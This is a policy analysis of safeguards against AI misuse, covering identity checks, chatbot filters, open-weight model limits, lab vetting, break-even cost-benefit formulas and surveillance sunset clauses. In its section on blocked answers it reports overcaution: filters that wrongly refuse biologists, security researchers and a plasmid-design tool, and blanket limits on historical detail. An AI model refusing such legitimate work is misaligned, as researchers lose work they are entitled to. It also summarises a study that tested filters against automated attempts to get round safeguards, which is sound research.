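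In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers, which rent out computers, verify the identity of foreign customers and record details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity rule would have covered ordinary customers as well as AI developers, and providers would have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign.

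A check limited to the largest training runs would intrude far less on privacy. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so the check would affect only a few companies, most of them already well known to their provider. But it would miss a lot of misuse, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used models that other people had trained.

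### Blocked answers

A model can refuse dangerous questions without anyone reading the conversation or users having to prove their identity. But these refusals also deny answers to people with a good reason to ask, including biologists, security researchers and students.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, is one of the few published measurements of how much safeguards against misuse restrict ordinary use. The researchers trained filters to block help with dangerous weapons and tested them with automatically generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

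An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate in one field. Suppose a safeguard wrongly refuses an extra 0.38% of all conversations, one conversation in 100 is about biology, and all the extra refusals occur there. Then 38% of biology conversations would be wrongly refused, and other users would notice nothing. The refusals are probably less concentrated than that, but biologists need to know the rate in their own field rather than the average.

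Newer filters appear to cause trouble for scientists. Sørensen writes that Anthropic's recent limits on biological work have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. Her example is SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells), which can no longer use a frontier model. This is one blogger's account, without measurements, and developers have not published data that would confirm or refute it, such as how often their filters block legitimate research.

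Some new limits reach beyond technical questions. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them, Bot Mutiny reports. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the details are available elsewhere online, so they should prevent little. OpenAI could answer that talking through a past massacre with a chatbot may encourage someone in a way that reading a news archive does not. Journalists and historians lose little while they can find the details elsewhere, but the loss will grow if people come to rely on chatbots for research.

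Verified access would let scientists use AI capabilities that filters now block, but they would lose their anonymity. It would also remove the filters for the group that probably gains the most from AI. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed an identity check. For trained people, keeping records and looking for unusual patterns of work may be more useful than blocking single questions, but it would mean monitoring them more closely.

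To repair a flaw, security researchers often need to show that an attacker could exploit it. When they ask an AI model for help with this, their request looks the same as a criminal's. If filters block such requests, researchers lose time, while criminals turn to an open model that does not refuse.

### Open-weight models and free speech

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run the model. The developer then can't scan conversations, ban users or stop people from removing the safety training. Proposals to limit open-weight models therefore focus on the release itself, for example by requiring tests or a licence for models above some level of capability.

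Limits on open models might have kept some hackers from getting the cheap models they used in autumn 2026. But an open model cannot be recalled after release, and American rules would not bind Chinese developers. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor open models for signs of danger but not restrict them yet.

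Restrictions on open models would mostly hurt universities, small companies, foreign developers and people who want privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anybody, and a person who dislikes chat monitoring can run one at home. If a government monitored chatbots and also restricted open models, it would remove the main way to avoid the monitoring.

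In the United States, opponents also invoke three court cases about computer code:

- *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, which the government treated as an export that needed a licence. A federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and too little court supervision. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.
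- *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
- *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas it expressed.

None of these cases concerned model weights, which are harder to defend as speech because nobody reads billions of numbers the way programmers read and learn from source code. A court that followed *Corley* would probably ask whether the government had a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether the rule restricted more speech than necessary. The evidence on uplift would then matter in law as well as in policy. A ban based on what novices can do with today's models would be difficult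 to defend, while one based on a demonstrated new capability would be more likely to survive.

*Bernstein* also suggests that a licence might survive in court if officials had to follow published criteria and meet a deadline, and the developer could get a quick hearing before a judge. The private letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 came with none of these safeguards.

### Vetting people who work in laboratories

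If skilled insiders are the greater danger, a government can check the people instead of the chatbots. Under American laws passed in 2001 and 2002, the FBI must clear everyone with access to listed pathogens and toxins. The rules exclude, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and citizens of countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Since 2012, employers have also had to keep assessing the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents.

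This affects far fewer people than chat monitoring does, and they know about it and agree to it. It can still clear people it should reject and put innocent people under suspicion. Ivins held a security clearance, and in 2011 a panel of behavioural experts concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him. Before the FBI focused on Ivins, it spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent scientist who had worked at the same laboratory. The government paid Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million in 2008.

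Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied how the new laws affected research on anthrax and Ebola by comparing publications from before and after. The number of papers and authors grew, although many had feared that the rules would drive scientists away. But authors left the field faster than in research on a bacterium that the rules did not cover, and each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding as before. Some of the extra cost may come from the sudden increase in biodefence funding rather than the rules, since new laboratories take years to produce results.

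Denmark regulates some knowledge as well as materials. According to Sørensen, a researcher there who develops certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses must ask the authorities whether the work needs a licence. She considers this requirement better than a blanket refusal because it applies to a capability and starts a discussion with a regulator who can approve the work.

Similar checks may spread to AI developers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of leading AI laboratories is a national security responsibility and not a private business decision. Vetting staff could help stop a spy from stealing a model. But American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a rule based on nationality would exclude many honest people to catch a few spies. Checking only the handful of employees who can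 copy a model's weights would be narrower and more useful.

### The vulnerable world argument

All these measures assume that a society can tolerate a few failures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would follow if it could not. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

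Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he imagines a world where anyone could build one at home from common materials. He assumes that in any large population a few people would want to cause mass destruction, even if they died doing it. If that were true of one person in ten million, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. Even if police stopped 99% of them, the other eight would each destroy a city.

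Bostrom concludes that a world in which a simple recipe let individuals cause mass destruction could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die, and the recipe couldn't be erased once it was known. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. A single country that refused to take part could leave every other country exposed, so the system would also need strong global government.

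Bostrom does not claim that a black ball exists, and he acknowledges the main objection, that surveillance on this scale could entrench a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a permanent world dictatorship would itself be a global catastrophe, and that a world government would make such a dictatorship more likely because no free country would remain outside it. A policy that removes a small risk of one disaster might therefore create a similar risk of another.

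The panopticon also has a base-rate problem. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of eight billion people each day, officers would face eight million daily false alarms.

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed instead to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as those for cleaner indoor air and more secure software. These protect people without surveillance. They are best suited to biological and cyber attacks, the main concerns about AI misuse, and would not help against a homemade bomb.

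Bostrom's logic is sound if the technology is as easy as he supposes, but current evidence does not suggest that biological weapons are nearly that easy to make. Nearly all the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed to finish the core tasks, even in a laboratory that others had equipped. An attacker also has to buy DNA or a machine that makes it, and a government can monitor those sales without monitoring everyone. There is good reason to protect such bottlenecks, because extreme surveillance becomes the only option when none are left.

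### Narrow controls now, or harsher ones later?

Civil liberties groups mostly object to how far monitoring might spread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in 2025 that the police should need a warrant to read chatbot conversations and that companies should resist bulk requests. In Canada, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026) warned that proposals made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting could bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance. BetaKit reported that Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that policy made in response to a horrific crime may create new harms without preventing similar crimes.

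Zajko's warning can also support acting early. A government that has no modest controls when an attack comes may write drastic ones within weeks, out of fear. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened American surveillance powers, within seven weeks of September 11. On this view, DNA screening, identity checks for the most dangerous tools and published rules for police referrals are partly a way to avoid a worse law later.

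The weakness of this reply is that an existing system is also easier to expand. If companies already scan every conversation for violence, a frightened legislature can add drugs, protests or immigration to the list without building a new system, much as officials stretched existing powers to collect phone records after 2001. After an attack, people may also conclude that the narrow controls failed and that broad ones are needed. The insurance argument therefore works better for controls that are hard to repurpose, such as DNA-screening databases, than for systems that read everyone's conversations, which could easily be used to track political opponents.

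Canada is a small test of both views. It had no law on chatbots when the shooting happened, and within two weeks ministers were threatening regulation. Yet the bill they introduced four months later left out the harshest option, a duty to search conversations. Meanwhile OpenAI, facing lawsuits and possible regulation, promised to review its detection thresholds and later restricted what ChatGPT will discuss with all its users, changes that no parliament voted on.

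## How can a government tell whether a safeguard is worth its cost?

The break-even calculation that made American counterterrorism spending look excessive also works for safeguards against AI misuse. For a rare disaster it is easier to ask how likely one attack would have to be than how many there would have to be each year. Rearranged to answer that, the formula is

p* = C ÷ (L × r)

where C is the safeguard's yearly cost, L is the loss from an attack, r is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes and p* is the break-even chance of an attack in a year.

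In an example with invented figures, a government makes AI companies check the identity of customers who want detailed help with virology and filter the answers everyone else gets. The rule costs $100 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of an engineered epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage.

p* = $100 million ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.1) = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

The rule is worth having if, without it, such an epidemic would happen more than about once every 1,000 years. Nobody can forecast epidemics that precisely, but an official only has to decide whether the true rate is above or below that threshold.

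If analysts think the chance is 0.3% a year, the rule is worth its cost. With the other inputs unchanged, it would fail the test only if the cost rose above $300 million, the loss fell below about $333 billion, or the share of risk removed fell below 3.3%. Several smaller errors together can also make it fail. At a cost of $150 million, a loss of $700 billion and a share of 6%, the break-even chance is 0.36%, which is higher than the analysts' estimate.

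| Change to the example | Break-even chance per year | Worth it at 0.3%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Yes |
| Cost rises to $1 billion | 1% | No |
| Loss falls to $100 billion | 1% | No |
| Loss rises to $10 trillion | 0.01% | Yes |
| Share of risk removed falls to 1% | 1% | No |
| Researchers lose $100 million of working time | 0.2% | Yes |
| Users lose privacy worth $500 million | 0.6% | No |
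| The rule delays a new drug by a month | 0.68% | No |

The last three rows add costs that don't appear in any budget. Four lost days a year for each of 50,000 biologists, at $500 a day, cost $100 million. If 100 million users would each pay $5 a year to avoid having their conversations scanned, the privacy cost is $500 million. A drug that saves 1,000 lives a year saves about 83 in a month, so at $7 million a life, a month's delay costs about $580 million.

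The dollar value placed on privacy is the least reliable of these figures, but an official can instead work out how high it must be to outweigh the rule's benefit. At a 0.3% chance, the rule prevents an average of $300 million of damage and costs $100 million before counting privacy, which leaves $200 million, or $2 for each user. The official then has to decide whether each user's loss of privacy outweighs that $2. Officials should reject some measures without this calculation, since Floyd's conditions rule out arbitrary detention whatever its net benefit.

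### How much of the risk does a safeguard remove?

Officials often have to guess how much of the risk a safeguard removes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how an AI developer could estimate this. The developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant and the risk if it released the assistant with no safeguards. It then measures how long people need to get around the safeguards and compares that time with the effort attackers are willing to spend.

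By this method, a safeguard can be useful even if people can break it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, estimates that about half of the people planning a biological attack give up each time the necessary effort doubles. On this estimate, a safeguard that adds three months of work would deter half of the people who would otherwise have needed three months but only a fifth of those who would have needed a year, and the more patient people are also the most likely to succeed.

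A safeguard on AI can remove only the risk that AI adds, so it may remove a smaller share of the total risk than it seems to. If AI raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.15% to 0.2%, perfect filters on every model would remove a quarter of the total risk.

Attackers can also switch models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that one company's safeguards achieve less if its competitors do not match them. If a filter stops 90% of attackers, but 80% of those it stops get the same help elsewhere, it removes only 18% of the risk.

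Finally, an attacker may have more than one way to get materials. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Closing one route completely lowers that chance to 30%, a reduction of about 41%.

### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti studied only what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one to five people, acting for no state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He left out anthrax, larger groups and governments, so his figures are probably a lower bound for biological misuse as a whole.

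He multiplied six quantities. The first four are the number of people with enough money to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The others are the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths. The table shows his central estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The last row is the product of the four above it.

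| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus as complex as influenza | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| **Yearly chance of an attack** | **0.59%** | **0.16%** | **0.03%** |

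The last row adds up to about a 0.77% chance of a release each year. Righetti estimates that a release has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk of an epidemic 0.15%, or about one every 670 years. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table are biologists with doctorates, but they account for about three quarters of the risk.

He then asked what would change if AI passed two thresholds. In a controlled trial, it would have to enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and help graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rated satisfactory. The risk of an epidemic would then rise to about 1.05% a year, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million a life, the 12,000 extra deaths would cost roughly $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people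 find new viruses, the figure would be 52,000 deaths.

These are estimates for a hypothetical model, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no gain of that size. The share of people in the trial who finished the core tasks without AI was well above the 1% that Righetti assumed for graduates, but the tasks were not identical to his.

Experts disagree most about three of the inputs:

- **Laboratory skill.** Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own field. Others thought that most novices could learn from online courses.
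- **Willingness to try.** Righetti judged that about two people in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. But public records can miss a lot. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists believe that more than ten people a year want to use it.
- **Whether a known virus would spread.** Survey answers fell into two camps, and he gave them little weight. His own 20% comes from a 40% chance that any known design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%.

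Six specialists and five people with outstanding forecasting records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates of the yearly risk. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, the critic of earlier bioterrorism warnings. The reviewers' median estimate was 0.1% now and 0.6% with the more capable AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read a draft of his reasoning first and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

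Anterola and colleagues considered the same kind of model for biological misuse and found the evidence too thin to set a numerical safety threshold. Righetti's estimate can still be useful, because an estimate too uncertain for a legal limit can be good enough for deciding whether to buy a cheap safeguard.

### What the estimate implies

Righetti expects an average of 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, and about $1.4 trillion of lost economic output. At $8.75 million a life, the total loss is about $23 trillion. The safeguard in the first example would then break even at

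$100 million ÷ ($23 trillion × 0.1) ≈ 0.004% a year, or once every 23,000 years.

Righetti's 90% range for the risk today is 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Even the low end is more than four times the break-even chance, so the safeguard is worth its cost however the dispute about novices is settled, provided it removes a tenth of the risk. A filter on AI could not do that today if AI adds less than a tenth of the risk.

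The result also depends on whose deaths a government counts. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if deaths were spread evenly, about 100,000 would be American. If the US government counts only those deaths, valued at roughly $0.9 trillion, the break-even chance goes back up to about 0.1%, and whether the safeguard is worth its cost becomes a close call. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore buy too little protection for the world, which is a practical argument for countries to share the cost.

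The report probably understates the danger in one respect. Its figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of 100,000 simulated results, but a cost-benefit calculation needs the average, which a few terrible outcomes pull up. If the results follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, the range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average about four times the median.

The formula behind the criticism of post-2001 spending can also favour a safeguard against something that has never happened. The new American counterterrorism measures needed to face 1,667 small bombings a year to break even, while the safeguard in the first example needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic each year. The safeguard costs 1/750 as much as those measures, and an epidemic would cause 10,000 times the loss of a small bombing. These two differences far outweigh the smaller share of risk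 that the safeguard removes.

Expensive programmes are much harder to justify under this formula. Suppose a government spent $75 billion a year to remove 10% of the risk of a $23 trillion epidemic. The programme would break even if the chance of the epidemic were about 3% a year, roughly three times Righetti's estimate for the more capable AI. He concludes that a risk of this size calls for "action, but not overreaction", and compares filters and controlled access with seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them.

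### Cyberattacks happen every year

For harm that occurs constantly, a government can divide a safeguard's yearly cost by the yearly damage to find the share of that damage the safeguard must prevent to be worth its cost.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cyberattacks cost the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In their illustrative calculation, giving the general public access to the most advanced models would add $67.9 billion in damage. A $100 million safeguard would have to prevent only 0.15% of that added damage to cover its cost. About three quarters of the added damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders use AI too. If defensive AI offset all the added damage from these crimes, $18.25 billion would remain, and the safeguard would have to prevent about 0.55% of it.

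The researchers chose most of these inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. A rule that limits access to the best models also slows people who repair software. If the delay allowed an extra $2 billion of damage, the safeguard would have to prevent about 3% of the added harm.

They also compare the total with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law on catastrophic risk. Among the release options for the most advanced models, only keeping them inside the company falls clearly below that level. As they acknowledge, the law's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a total for the year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of release. It therefore supports measuring safeguards better, but gives little reason to keep a model off the market.

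### When the loss has no limit

If L is infinite, the break-even chance is zero, and any safeguard that might help at all passes the test. The table applies the same test to four safeguards with invented costs and effects. The fourth column uses a 0.2% yearly chance of an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, which makes the expected loss $2 billion a year.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the loss is $1 trillion? | Worth it if the loss is unlimited? | Cost per percentage point of risk removed |
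|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | $100 million | 10% | Yes, prevents $200 million | Yes | $10 million |
| Filter AI answers about viruses | $80 million | 5% | Yes, prevents $100 million | Yes | $16 million |
| Warning posters in laboratories | $5 million | 0.1% | No, prevents $2 million | Yes | $50 million |
| Scan everyone's conversations | $2 billion | 12% | No, prevents $240 million | Yes | $167 million |

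If the possible loss is treated as unlimited, a cost-benefit test will justify any safeguard that reduces the risk at all, whether it is a poster or a DNA check. An official who calls a threat "existential" therefore no longer has to estimate how likely an attack is or how well the safeguard works, which leaves an auditor with no estimates to check.

Mueller and Stewart argue that when risk analysis seems to fail on huge but very unlikely losses, the fault lies in how people use the result, not in the method. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse. AI safeguards have the same problem. A filter on virology questions might prevent an engineered plague, or it might delay the vaccine that would have stopped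 a natural one. If the losses on both sides are treated as unlimited, the calculation cannot show whether the filter is worth its cost.

### Comparing safeguards with one another

The last column of the table can be calculated without knowing the probability or the loss. An official who thinks the yearly chance is 0.02% and one who thinks it is 5% should therefore buy these safeguards in the same order, starting with DNA screening, and will disagree only about where to stop. If the expected loss is $2 billion a year, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $20 million, so an official should stop after the filters.

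Such a list needs updating after every purchase. If DNA screening and AI filters stop the same people, the filters will remove less than 5% once the screening is in place. The list also works only for comparing measures against the same danger, since a one-point cut in epidemic risk and a one-point cut in fraud are worth very different amounts.

A government can compare safeguards against different dangers by their cost per life saved. Preventing a tenth of the 2,000 yearly deaths in Righetti's figure would save 200 lives, and at $100 million a year that is $500,000 each. Among the American safety rules that Mueller and Stewart list, seat belts and air bags cost about $140,000 per life saved and the 1989 asbestos ban about $187 million. Regulators are generally very reluctant to go above $10 million. By that standard the safeguard is a good purchase, but it is not the cheapest way to save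 lives. Mueller and Stewart also cite a group of experts who estimated that $2 billion for immunisation and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million people, at roughly $1,300 each.

### How much should the worst case count?

Putting a limit on otherwise unlimited losses doesn't help if the limit is still too high. If an epidemic killed all eight billion people alive, the loss at $8.75 million each would be $70,000 trillion, and a $100 million safeguard that removed 10% of the risk would break even if such an epidemic were expected once in 70 million years. Anybody could justify the safeguard by asserting a one-in-a-million chance. A limit on the loss therefore has to come with a rule about probabilities, such as requiring officials to give a range and explain where it comes from.

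Whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on whether the worst epidemics are counted. Righetti found that most estimates of an epidemic's average death toll lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $5.9 billion a year using the highest average in the first range and $1.4 billion using the highest in the second. A $100 million safeguard is worth its cost in both cases, while a $3 billion safeguard is worth its cost only if the worst epidemics are counted.

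The opposite objection is that a cap hides the events a safeguard is meant to prevent. Righetti gave his reviewers a simplified example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths, nearly all of it from the worst case. An official who dismissed that case as far-fetched would expect 50,000 deaths, about a twentieth of the average.

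A government can do the calculation with and without the worst case and publish both results. If both lead to the same conclusion, it doesn't need to settle the argument about the worst case. If they don't, the people who rely on the worst case should have to show that the safeguard would work against it, as Mueller and Stewart asked of those who cited nuclear terrorism to justify guards and scanners. For example, a filter that stops novices from copying a known virus may do nothing to stop a skilled team from designing a new one. If so, the filter's risk reduction, r, is close to zero for that epidemic, and a larger estimated loss does little to justify the filter's cost.

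## How can emergency measures be kept from outlasting the emergency?

A safeguard that is justified this year may not be in five years, if the danger shrinks or attackers find a way around it. Someone then has to end it. Floyd's conditions for just securitization require leaders to withdraw emergency measures once the threat is over, but officials are rarely the first to notice that they no longer need a power. Lawmakers can plan for this with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. Congress put sunset clauses on two of the best-known American surveillance powers. Both have expired, but agencies could keep using each power for some time afterwards.

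### Phone records, 2001 to 2020

Before September 11, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let investigators demand only four kinds of business records, such as those of vehicle rental firms, and they needed specific facts pointing to a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this to "any tangible things" and required investigators only to state that the records were for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six extensions between then and 2011. One lasted five weeks, and another was part of a defence spending act.

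Meanwhile the NSA was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The agency began in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 it relied on court orders under Section 215. The orders came up for renewal about every ninety days, according to an official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014). That makes about 28 renewals in seven years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which granted them, heard only the government's side. The programme had expiry dates in both the court and Congress, but neither stopped it, because hardly anyone who might have objected knew it existed.

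In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to journalists. Two groups with access to secret files then examined it. President Obama's review group concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted in Just Security) and that investigators could have obtained what they needed in time with ordinary orders. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Perez (2014) reported that the programme had helped to identify one terrorist in seven years, and the board thought the police would have found that suspect anyway.

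The board split three to two, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* quotes Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director and member of Obama's review group, who wrote that the programme "would likely have prevented 9/11" if it had existed then. His claim is consistent with the review group's finding, which described the years when the programme ran.

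The oversight board could not give the NSA orders, but the sunset clause forced Congress to act. Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived it but ended bulk collection. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request only those connected to particular suspects. FCW reported that in 2018 the NSA still obtained more than 434 million call records by targeting 11 people, though some of the records were duplicates.

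The NSA stopped using the new system in early 2019, after technical faults repeatedly gave it records it had no right to hold. The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the power permanent. In February 2020 the oversight board reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI information it did not already have only twice. Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020, when the House left town without passing a Senate bill to extend it, according to the digital rights group EFF. The law went back to its wording of October 25, 2001. Investigators could still use the expired powers in investigations opened before the deadline, and the Department of Justice later acknowledged that they had done so in a limited number of cases.

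### Section 702, 2008 to 2026

Congress enacted Section 702 of FISA in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collected messages that targets sent to Americans, and the FBI could search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

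That search is the main point of dispute. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on what the numbers since then show. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters can call that restraint, but critics can answer that the total doesn't show whether the remaining searches were justified.

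In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days and then by 45 more, The Washington Times (2026) reported. To pass the second extension, Senate leaders agreed with Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the law, to have a secret court opinion released within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Wyden said the court had found "major compliance problems", CyberScoop reported. As of early December, the government had still not published the court's order.

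Two accounts attribute the expiry of Section 702 on June 12 to causes unrelated to whether the surveillance worked. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that wants a stricter law, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, adds that Democratic support collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

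The surveillance did not stop either. The court had approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals remain valid until they run out, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. Congress had not decided by November 18.

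### Why one programme ended

The power used to collect phone records in bulk and Section 702 both had sunset clauses, and Snowden's documents exposed the use of both in the same month. Sunset clauses and disclosure alone therefore cannot explain why Congress ended the bulk collection but kept Section 702 for another eleven years.

| | Bulk phone records | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| **People affected** | Nearly all Americans with a phone | Foreigners abroad, and Americans in contact with them |
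| **Evidence of value** | No investigation in which it made a concrete difference | Officials say over 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on it |
| **Alternative** | Ordinary orders for particular records | A separate court order for each target |
| **What independent reviewers found in 2014** | Minimal value | Valuable |
| **Outcome** | Ended in 2015 | Law expired in 2026, collection continues for now |

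The oversight board examined Section 702 six months after it examined the phone records programme, and judged Section 702 valuable. Its advice therefore distinguished between the two programmes, and Congress roughly followed it. Administrations of both parties also wanted to keep Section 702. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the Biden administration championed renewal and opposed a warrant requirement. But most people whose messages the agencies collect under Section 702 cannot vote in American elections, and two cases are too few to tell how much that mattered.

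McDaniel (2026) reports the government's figure about the president's briefing in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures how much officials use the information, and they might have learned some of it in other ways.

### An expiry date needs evidence behind it

The surveillance record suggests that a sunset clause for an AI power should require the agency to justify renewing the power. For example, a power to shut down a model, or to make companies report their users, could expire after three years unless the agency showed how often it had used the power, what it had achieved that a narrower measure could not, and what harm it had done to innocent people. Congress could then repeat the break-even calculation with real figures and vote on the power separately from the defence bill. If the NSA had faced this rule in 2009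 or 2011, it would have had to name an investigation in which the phone records had been decisive, and the board's later search suggests it could not have done so.

The House Intelligence Committee's 2026 review asked for longer periods between renewals of Section 702. Longer periods would spare the agencies repeated last-minute votes, but they would also let a useless programme run longer before Congress had to vote on it again. Section 215 was in the middle of a four-year extension when Snowden exposed the phone records programme run under it.

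Short time limits also fail if nobody argues against the government. Officials could renew the FRONTIER Act's short orders against a model on a fresh finding, much as the court kept renewing the phone records orders. A company has much less reason to fight an order to hand over its customers' data than one that takes away its product, and no phone company had challenged the bulk orders before the Snowden disclosures. A court that reviews secret demands for chatbot users' data would therefore need a lawyer to argue for the users. Congress moved partway toward this in 2015, when it told the surveillance court to appoint outside advisers in important cases.

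The most serious objection to expiry dates is that they may remove a protection the country still needs. There is little evidence on this. EFF notes that the intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the 2015 lapse, but that lapse lasted only a day. The effects of the 2026 lapse are not yet known because collection continues. After March the government would generally need a court order for each target, and a court that handles hundreds of such applications a year could not handle 350,000. A wind-down period reduces the danger of a sudden gap, but a year-long one also removes most of the pressure on Congress to decide.

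Expiry can also remove limits on government. When Section 702 lapsed, so did the rest of its part of FISA, including a rule that agencies need a court order to target an American abroad. Six days earlier, two senior Republican senators had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A power that Congress lets expire may return in a form that Congress does not control. The phone records programme moved in the opposite direction, after running for years on the president's authority alone.

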